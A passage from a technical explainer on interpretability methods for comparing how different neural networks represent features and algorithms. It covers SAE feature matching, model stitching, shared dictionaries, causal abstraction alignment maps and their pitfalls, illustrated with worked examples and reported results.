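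The formula can give a perfect score to two sets that are easy to tell apart. Suppose model 1's variants are all nearly identical, while model 2's are so diverse that they resemble model 1's variants more than each other. Then every check for model 1 counts towards s and none for model 2 does, so s/n = 1. Reporting the results for each model separately would reveal the problem.

The variants in the permutation experiment had two to six layers and widths of 32 to 2,048, so a similar design can't explain why variants of one algorithm matched. For the language models, Sun and Toneva created variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with those the heads produce when the sentence's two names are swapped. Here, differences in training data and design may account for some of the distance between GPT-2 and Pythia. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly congruent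 with GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, ordinary next-word prediction and naming a word's part of speech from examples such as "tree:noun, run:verb". The tasks had a congruity of 0.48. The score was significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence, but not when it was an article or a preposition. This fits the idea that closing a sentence depends mostly on grammar. But 0.48 is higher than the average of 0.43 between different sorting methods, so scores from different experiments are not comparable and each experiment needs its own baseline.

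The main theoretical result relates the distance between two algorithms, d_alg, to the distance between the models' representations, d_repr:

(d_repr − a) / (L + 1) ≤ d_alg ≤ d_repr + κ₁ + κ₂ + b

L measures how sharply the representations react to changes in the underlying circuit, and a and b are error terms that include any difference between the models' outputs. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of each algorithm can differ from one another. The left side means that models with very different representations can't be using nearly equivalent algorithms, unless the error terms or a large L account for the difference. The right side means that similar representations imply similar algorithms, but only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. If we describe an algorithm only as "give the right answer", every network that solves the task implements it, so κ is huge and similar representations don't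 show that the algorithms are similar.

The error terms can also be large. The theory assumes that a linear map can approximately recover each layer's representation from the model's output. If a layer holds a lot of information irrelevant to the output, this assumption fails and the bounds become loose.

The method doesn't entirely avoid interpretation either. Someone has to decide which changes leave the algorithm intact, and Sun and Toneva say that this choice determines the comparison's level of detail. Standard patching methods can find parts that don't matter for a task, which is easier than explaining the parts that do.

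One use they propose is to study a small model in place of a large one. For example, they found Pythia-2.8B equivalent to Pythia-160M on the sentences about John and Mary, so an explanation of the smaller model should also hold for the larger one. That explanation would not locate each variable in the larger model, so someone who had found the feature for the repeated name in the smaller model would still have to find its counterpart in the larger one and test it with a swap.

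## Do features matched across models do the same work?

Model Alignment Search can compare a variable in two models only after someone has guessed which variable to look for. In feature matching, researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model to get thousands of candidate features, then look for pairs across the models.

Each SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector w determines when the feature is active. The feature's value on an activation h is roughly wᵀh plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. The decoder vector d is what the feature adds to the reconstruction of h. Most matching methods compare either when two features are active or where their decoder vectors point. A feature's effect also depends on how later layers respond to it, so two features that match well by either method can still have different effects.

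### Features that depend on the random seed

Even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn many different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

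Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and its cosine similarity to it was only 0.10.

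Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. SAEs that penalise the total activity of their features were also more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features for each input. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features that the model really uses. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report a score for it.

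The features that fail to reappear may matter less than you would expect from how many there are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were half the size of theirs and the matching rule compared only decoder vectors.

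They then deleted features from the reconstruction and let GPT-2 continue from the result. Deleting stable features raised the next-token loss much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often and less strongly. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones. However, average loss is a poor guide to rare concepts. A feature for deception could be active on so few tokens that deleting it hardly changes the average, but still be the one we are looking for.

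Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, together they occupied much the same subspace each time. For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional subspace with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same subspace, but the highest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other is 0.67, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7.

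Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, but where one does, the subspace is a better unit than the single feature. Swapping the whole subspace could then succeed even though no individual feature has a match.

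A feature can have an understandable label without being reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. So two features with sensible, similar labels may both be artifacts of the SAEs.

All these experiments kept the underlying model fixed. Retraining the model changes its axes too. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on LessWrong, reports that an SAE trained on one of nine Pythia-70M models that differ only in their seeds fails badly on the others, and argues that the features are the same up to a rotation. A low match rate between two models can therefore come from the SAEs, from the choice of axes or from a real difference in what the models represent. To tell these apart, we need at least the match rate for two SAEs trained on the same model.

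### Pairing features by activity and by context

The most direct way to pair features from different models is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' values. This needs no map between the activation spaces, but the tokens must line up, and one model may represent "unbelievable" as a single token while another splits it into three. *SharedSAE* therefore cuts the text into the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in every model, and compares the activations at the last token of each stretch.

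Correlation also requires the two features to be active on the very same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, relax this. They describe each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is, and place these tokens in one reference space, such as the activations of a chosen layer. The distance between features i and j is the least it costs to turn one weighted set of tokens into the other:

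D(i, j) = min Σ π_pq · c(z_p, z_q)

Here z_p and z_q are the positions of two tokens, c is the distance between them, and π_pq is how much weight moves from one to the other. The minimum is over all ways of moving the weight that turn the first set exactly into the second. Finding this minimum is known as optimal transport.

Suppose the positions lie on a line. Feature F is equally active on tokens at 0 and 1, G on tokens at 0.1 and 1.1, and H on tokens at 10 and 11. No two of these features are active on the same token, so we can't tell from correlation that F is closer to G than to H. The transport distance is 0.1 between F and G and 10 between F and H.

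Cao and colleagues used the method to match features between layers of one model and found it more accurate than comparing decoder vectors, especially for layers far apart. It could also distinguish several features for adding particular digits, which other methods confused. But the result depends on which layer is used as the reference space. If harmful requests lie close to harmless questions on the same subject in that layer, features for the two will look alike.

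Both methods match features only by when they are active. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that instead tests whether two features matched between SAEs have the same effect when deleted, and whether one can substitute for the other.

### Carrying features across with a map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, don't search for pairs at all. They learn a map between two residual streams and use it to carry each feature into the other model. For a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family, they fit two affine maps,

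h_B ≈ P h_A + b  and  h_A ≈ Q h_B + c

on activations from the same web text. Training minimises the squared error of each map plus the squared error of each round trip, from A to B and back and from B to A and back. The correct next token plays no part, so this is the direct-matching form of stitching.

To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other and measured the next-token loss (lower is better):

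| Models (A and B) | A alone | B alone | A into B | B into A | A to B to A | B to A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models share many features and that the weaker model limits performance. This interpretation fits GPT-2 small into medium, where the combination performs about as well as the small model alone. But in the other two pairs, putting A into B gives a higher loss than either model alone. For Pythia, the loss is 0.85 higher than for B alone, which means the probability of the correct token is typically lower by a factor of about 2.3.

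The round trips show why an accurate map between models isn't enough to establish that matched features do the same work. Mapping an activation from Gemma 2B to 9B and back barely raises the loss (2.53 instead of 2.52), but running the rest of the 9B model on the translated activation raises it a lot. The translation preserves the information, but the larger model's later layers can't fully use it in that form.

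The maps carry over single features as follows. If a feature in A has encoder vector w, decoder vector d and constant β, its counterpart in B has

value = σ( wᵀ(Q h_B + c) + β )  and  decoder vector = P d

where σ is the SAE's activation function. In other words, the counterpart is active when the original would be active on B's activation translated into A's space, and it writes the translated decoder vector. Every feature in A gets a counterpart in this way, even if B has no such feature of its own, so the existence of a counterpart is no evidence of a shared concept.

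A good fit between the whole translated dictionary and B is one sign of a shared feature space. For GPT-2, the original SAE left 11% of the variance unexplained in the small model, and its translation left 39% unexplained in the medium model. The figures were 17% and 52% for Pythia, and 21% and 42% for Gemma. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a dictionary from a smaller space can't cover all the dimensions of a larger one.

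The translated dictionaries were still useful starting points for training. To reach high levels of fit, training an SAE for the larger Pythia model from the translation took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. The translated features also changed direction less during training than randomly initialized ones, which suggests that the map had placed many of them near directions that suit B.

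### Steering by language

Chen and colleagues also tested what some carried directions do. For each of 20 European languages, they took the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text, and scaled it to length 1. Call this direction v. To steer, they set the activation's value along v to a typical value for the language:

h_new = h + (z̄ − vᵀh) v

They measured z̄ afresh in the receiving model, so only the direction comes from the other one. The prompts were 163 English requests that didn't ask for any particular language. Without steering, at most 1% of the answers were in the target language. With steering, the percentages for some of the languages were:

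| Language | Gemma 9B, own direction | Gemma 9B, direction from 2B | Gemma 2B, own direction | Gemma 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 | 76 | 63 |

The German result is good evidence that the matched features share an effect, because an unrelated direction would be unlikely to make a model answer English questions in German.

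The failures reflect the map more than the models. Gemma 9B's own Greek direction makes it answer in Greek 87% of the time, but the map from the 2B model doesn't find that direction. Languages that were more common in a sample of the web text used to train the maps tended to transfer better, so a map trained on more Greek might succeed. Someone who tried only the direction mapped from the 2B model could wrongly conclude that the larger model has no such feature.

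French shows the opposite problem, since the direction carried over from the smaller model worked far better in Gemma 9B than the larger model's own ("native") direction. The same was true of Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Either the 9B model's own vectors point the wrong way, or their typical values are the wrong strength for steering. In both cases, the native result isn't the upper limit it seems to be. Chen and colleagues' summary measure divides the carried direction's success rate by the native one's and caps the ratio at 1, so these cases count as perfect transfers.

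Steering towards formats, such as particular ways of laying out an answer, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these steering directions at the end of a chat prompt, which contains special tokens that were not in the map's training data.

### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues then looked at which kinds of feature transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences, changing the content but keeping the structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active somewhere in every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list, for instance, would be structural.

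Chen and colleagues measure transfer by combining a feature's activity with a rough estimate of its effect. At each token, they multiply the feature's value by how much its decoder vector directly raises the score of the actual next token, then correlate this product between the original feature and its translation. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features were more divided, with many transferring very well and many badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, while the machinery for grammar stays similar.

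That would be a problem for transferring specific concepts, but the evidence for it is indirect. The measure is computed without changing any features, and it does not account for what later layers do with them. A translated feature is also, by construction, active when the original would be active on a translated activation, so a high correlation partly reflects the quality of the map.

One test, by Chen and colleagues, did intervene on the model. They found a feature in GPT-2 small that in effect switches off a later attention head by making it attend to the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. They transferred the feature to GPT-2 medium and removed its contribution to the input of individual heads. One head then attended less to the marker, so the feature had kept its role there. But the feature had the opposite effect on another head in GPT-2 medium, helping to switch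 it on.

They call this result somewhat mysterious. It shows a difference between the models only if no head in GPT-2 small responds the same way. In any case, many later components can read a feature's direction and respond to it differently, so a match on one head can't show that two features do the same work overall.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching features after training, one can train a single dictionary on several models at once. Feature 500 is then supposed to be the same feature in each model, though it has a separate encoder and decoder vector for each. There are several ways to do this:

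- A crosscoder combines the activations of all the models into one set of feature values, from which it reconstructs each model's activation. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find what changed between a model and a fine-tuned version of it.
- A universal SAE picks one model at random for each batch of training data, computes the feature values from that model alone, and reconstructs all the models from them.
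- SPARC gives each model its own feature values but selects one set of active features for all of them, by adding up the values.
- SharedSAE also selects by adding up values, but first scales each model's values to the same overall size, so that no model dominates. Half the time during training, one random model makes the selection alone.

The random selection in SharedSAE matters because a shared selection makes features look more alike than they are. If one decision switches feature 500 on in every model, its values will correlate across models partly because of that shared decision. With joint selection, SPARC had higher correlations than SharedSAE. When each model selected its own features, SharedSAE's correlations were higher than SPARC's and 1.8 times as high as those between separate SAEs matched after training.

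SharedSAE was also the best of the shared dictionaries at explaining the activations of its four models when each model worked alone:

| Dictionary | Average share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 |
| SPARC | 0.613 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 |

Each model selected 128 features per token, but on average only 59 of these were common to all four models.

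A new model can join later by learning an encoder and decoder that work with the existing features, which stay fixed. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after the dictionary was trained, the new encoder and decoder explained as much variance as an SAE trained only for that model. This is a stronger result than a high correlation, because training pushes the new encoder to choose the same features as the old models but can't guarantee that those features will describe the new model well. It still doesn't show that the new model uses each feature in the same way.

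### Do shared features have shared effects?

SharedSAE does test features' effects, and these agree less across models than the features' activity does. A language model labelled the features, and an automatic evaluation scored each label on each of the four models. Scores for how clearly the label described the text that activates a feature had a correlation of more than 0.9 between models. Scores for faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the labels were chosen. The correlation was 0.52 for how well a feature reflects its input and 0.48 for how well it influences the output.

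These figures measure whether a feature that scores well in one model also scores well in another, not whether it has the same effect in both. Two features could each have a strong effect but score low because that effect fits the label badly. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because judging a model's writing after steering is harder than judging which texts activate a feature.

In more direct tests, the same feature tended to promote overlapping sets of words in all four models, with far more overlap than between mismatched features, and steering with it moved every model towards the same concept. But the agreement was well short of perfect, and features that only detect particular tokens never steered any of the models. The paper concludes that functional alignment is partial, meaning that researchers can use the same features to study and steer the models, but each model uses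 them somewhat differently.

These experiments raise a feature's value in each model separately. To test whether those values are also interchangeable between the models, we would need to take the value of feature 500 from one model's run, rescale it and insert it into the other model's run on a different text.

### A shared space for whole activations

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) translate the activations of several models into one shared space before training a single ordinary SAE there. Each model has its own encoder into this 3,072-dimensional space and its own decoder out of it. The encoders and decoders are trained to reconstruct each model's activations, both from its own activations and from those of the other models, and to bring the models' shared-space vectors for the same text closer together.

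The space was trained on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, and OLMo 2 7B was attached later without changing the space. The SAE had 32,768 features, 32 of which were active on each input. For every pair of models, overlap was measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means the models share 24 of their 32 active features. Overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, although the SAE was not trained on it.

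This is less surprising than the comparison with chance makes it seem, because training had already moved the activations for the same text close together, and similar vectors activate similar features in the same SAE. The overlap measures how well the translation works, and a quarter of the active features still differed. For the 590 individual features that the researchers examined, the median overlap between the inputs that activated them most was 0.57.

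The figures also apply only to models that passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama, and kept the candidates for which the map usually identified the activation for the right text among 4,096. Four candidates passed with scores of at least 98%, while five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below 5%. SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3 model, so failing the test may reflect the limits of the linear map more than differences in the features.

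Kim and colleagues also tested effects, but only for whole activations. When they replaced a model's activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction, the next-token loss rose by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone and at least 4.5 for an activation of all zeros. The shared features therefore carry most of the information that the later layers use. Since the reconstruction combines all the active features, we can't tell from this test which of them do the same work in different models.

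Another experiment translated one model's activation at the last token into a second model, whose later layers then predicted the next token. The prediction matched the second model's usual one 72% to 88% of the time, whereas the two models on their own agreed on 59% to 67% of tokens. Agreement with the first model hardly rose above that baseline. The translated activation seems to have supplied information about the text, while the second model determined how that information affected the prediction. But some of the information could have come from the second model's own activations for the earlier tokens, which were left in place.

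### Concepts and the decisions that depend on them

A method for image classifiers comes closer to testing effects one concept at a time. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare two networks as follows:

1. Take the images that a network assigns to one class, cut them into patches, and split the activations into ten concepts, A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a concept's direction, and the matching column of U gives its strength in every patch.
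2. Train a sparse linear regression to predict the strengths of each concept in network 1 from the activations of network 2. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the concept's similarity.
3. Estimate how much each concept contributes to network 1's decisions.
4. Replace one concept's strengths in network 1 with the predicted ones, rebuild the activations, and let network 1 classify the result.

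To allow for regression errors, they repeat the replacement with strengths predicted from network 1's own activations and compare the two results.

The first test of the method compared two networks with a known difference. One learned to recognise birds from photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. For the other, the square appeared at random on half of all pictures, so it didn't help identify the species. Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test images. The first network had developed a concept for the pink square, which had about zero similarity to anything in the second network. Two other concepts had high similarity across the networks.

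Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of ordinary networks and found that most concepts had medium or high similarity. When they replaced a concept that mattered for the decision with a prediction of it, lower similarity led to larger changes in the output. But when the concept mattered little, even a very poor prediction left the output almost unchanged. Similarity alone would therefore have been misleading, because some large differences didn't affect behaviour while some moderate ones did.

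A few important concepts also appeared in only one network. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, but the closest prediction of it from a small vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to the people lifting them.

Like a one-way stitch, the replacement test shows whether network 2 contains enough information to supply a concept to network 1, but not whether network 2 uses that information. The inserted strengths also come from the same image, so nothing should change if the replacement is correct. Taking them from a different image would turn the test into an interchange intervention. For example, one could take the strength of "hands lifting a barbell" from a picture of a weightlifter, insert it into network 1 while it processes a picture of an empty gym, and check whether network 1's confidence in "barbell" rises.

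## When does a successful swap mislead?

A network may answer "five" after we insert the value that a supposed count feature takes on a picture of five objects, even if that value doesn't stand for five. The alignment map behind the swap may have supplied the answer, or the swap may have put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. The value may also stand for a different concept that predicts the same answer.

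### Maps that can match anything

DAS uses rotations, but the general theory of causal abstraction also allows any other reversible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

1. One could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
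2. No two inputs have the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network solves the task.

The adder from earlier shows how the proof works. We choose a map that turns each activation into new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. We can then say that the first coordinate holds the sum of the first two numbers, because the input determines that sum. We then insert the first coordinate from (5, 0, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3). The result mixes coordinates from two inputs, which never happens in a normal run, so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. We pick an unused one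 that makes the network output 8, as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis had been that the coordinate holds the sum of the first and third numbers, we would have picked one that gives 16. We can't run out of activations, because the swaps are countable and uncountably many activations lead to any given output.

If the map between two features is a lookup table of the right answers, every swap succeeds because of the map. A map like this could also make features of two unrelated models interchangeable.

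The proof shows that such maps exist but leaves open whether training can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as nonlinear alignment maps. On the same-or-different task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, while the nonlinear maps were close to perfect in all three. The nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights. On a second logic task, one of two algorithms fitted better with rotations in the later layers, but both fitted almost perfectly with nonlinear maps.

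The language-model experiment used sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, and the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, whereas the IIA for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy.

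Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way, but with more powerful maps, success may not be evidence of anything. There is no agreed way to decide when a map is too powerful.

### How far does restricting the map help?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues note that nobody has found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do store some variables that way. But most searches have used linear maps, which would probably miss a variable stored nonlinearly.

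Linear maps can also mislead. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, a rotation achieved a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task. Sun and Toneva point out that two causal models can have more than one valid alignment map. In their theory, they use only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which also stops a map from amplifying faint traces of information. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three other safeguards: giving each variable its own separate part of the network, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It describes these as partial remedies because a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

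In a more fundamental reply, Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They are willing to accept that a network "implements" every algorithm in this minimal sense, since the map would let us control the output. But they deny that this gives a good explanation, because we usually want to predict what a system will do on untested inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces are the same. We would expect the child to do this with arrows too if they use a general notion of sameness, but not if they use a lookup table that covers only shapes and faces.

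One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Their main tests used new sentences containing names from the training set. When they used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random network but remained perfect on the trained one, where rotations also did reasonably well. The right kind of new input can therefore expose a lookup table even if the map is very flexible. However, this was one task in one model, and passing the test doesn't show which of several algorithms the trained network uses.

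### Waking a dormant direction

Linear maps can mislead in another way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron records x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third does any work. Here are the results of different swaps from x = 5 into a run on x = 2:

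| What we swap | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Second neuron | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (2, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping either of the first two neurons alone has no effect, but swapping the direction halfway between them produces the correct output. The two runs differ by 3/√2 along this direction, entirely because of the first neuron. Swapping in that difference adds 1.5 to both neurons, which activates the second neuron and raises the output by 3. A search such as DAS could choose this direction just as easily as the third neuron, because swapping either one gives the right answer every time.

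Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be common in transformer MLPs. An MLP has many more hidden neurons than its output to the residual stream has dimensions, so its hidden activations carry information along many directions that don't affect its output. On the two-name task in GPT-2, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up under further tests, and they consider swaps there less prone to the problem. Dormant directions may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

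Their test for such cases splits the direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does, then repeats the swap with only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the original swap probably depended on a dormant direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the part of the third neuron's direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping only that part retains 20% of the effect. The misleading direction retains 40%, so the test rates the good direction as worse. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the swapped part to length 1, which they say makes the good direction look even worse. In this example, rescaling instead makes both directions retain their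 full effect, because a network with one output reads only one direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the misleading direction here. It may work better in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Swaps in the MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, while GPT-2 is 91.6% accurate on the task. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a graded measure of how much a swap reduces the difference between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and say that DAS routinely does much better on real variables, reaching about 85% in one study. The objection is a good one for results based on IIA, but it doesn't help studies that measure shifts in the odds between two words, such as those on filler-gap sentences.

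Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". We can rewrite the tiny network's output as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

The network can be described as having three copies of x, two of which normally cancel out, with the swap changing one of those two. This description is true of the network. Makelov and colleagues also discuss it, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of features that exactly cancel out.

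Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the dispute is about what an explanation is for. If the aim is to control the network, a dormant direction works as well as any other. But calling two features the same concept is a claim about what the network does in ordinary runs, where the dormant direction contributes nothing, so Makelov and colleagues' objection stands for that purpose.

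### States that never occur naturally

The dormant neuron is one example of a swap that creates an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. For almost any shape other than a box lined up with the axes, some swaps land outside it. They also tested three methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. Each method's altered activations differed more from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

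A swap that produces unnatural activations is harmless if the unnatural part lies in the behavioural null space, where it doesn't affect the output. For example, suppose later layers depend on the exact value of feature a but only on whether feature b is above zero. In normal runs, b is about 1 when a is small and about 10 when a is large. A swap can combine a large a with a b of 1, which never happens naturally, but the output doesn't change because b is still above zero. We can still conclude that the network uses a and b in this way. A claim about the individual steps inside a later layer would be less safe, because the unnatural combination may change some of those steps even if the effects cancel out by the end.

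The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affect the output after an intervention. In one of their examples, a layer with three units assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. To turn a class B activation into class A, they add the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

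| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention produces the predicted answer, but through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. The result therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. This example is closer to steering than to an interchange intervention, but swapping a badly chosen subspace can have the same effect.

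An unnatural activation can also change the output in some contexts and not in others. Grant and colleagues added a class C to the network, which it normally chooses only if a signal from the context is above 1. After the same intervention, a signal of 0.75 is enough, so someone who tested only weaker signals would not notice the change.

Their correction is to train the alignment map with the extra target that helped MAS when one of two networks was out of reach, which keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. Here the target is the average of natural activations with the intended values, and the training objective is

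L = L_DAS + ε( ½‖ĥ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_target) )

where ĥ is the swapped activation and ε sets how much the second part counts. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε made the swapped activations more natural without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, Grant and colleagues used a version of the new target on its own in place of the DAS error. The resulting maps worked better on classes that had not been used to train them, and maps that produced less natural activations tended to transfer less well (R² = 0.73).

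This only partly solves the problem. The method reduces harmless and harmful deviations alike, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. An average of natural activations may also not be a natural activation. The average for class A in the table is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose total is 0, so the network wouldn't assign it to class A. The method also needs natural examples of the combination that the swap is meant to create. If every group of five objects in the data is blue, there is no natural activation for five red objects, which is the combination we would need to separate number from colour.

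### Many explanations with a perfect score

If a network is small enough, we can check every possible explanation and count how many pass. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. These two methods have different intermediate variables, so we might expect swaps to reveal which one the network uses.

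Méloux and colleagues tested these two algorithms and found 159 ways of assigning the variables to parts of the network with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. When they looked for circuits first and interpreted them afterwards, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

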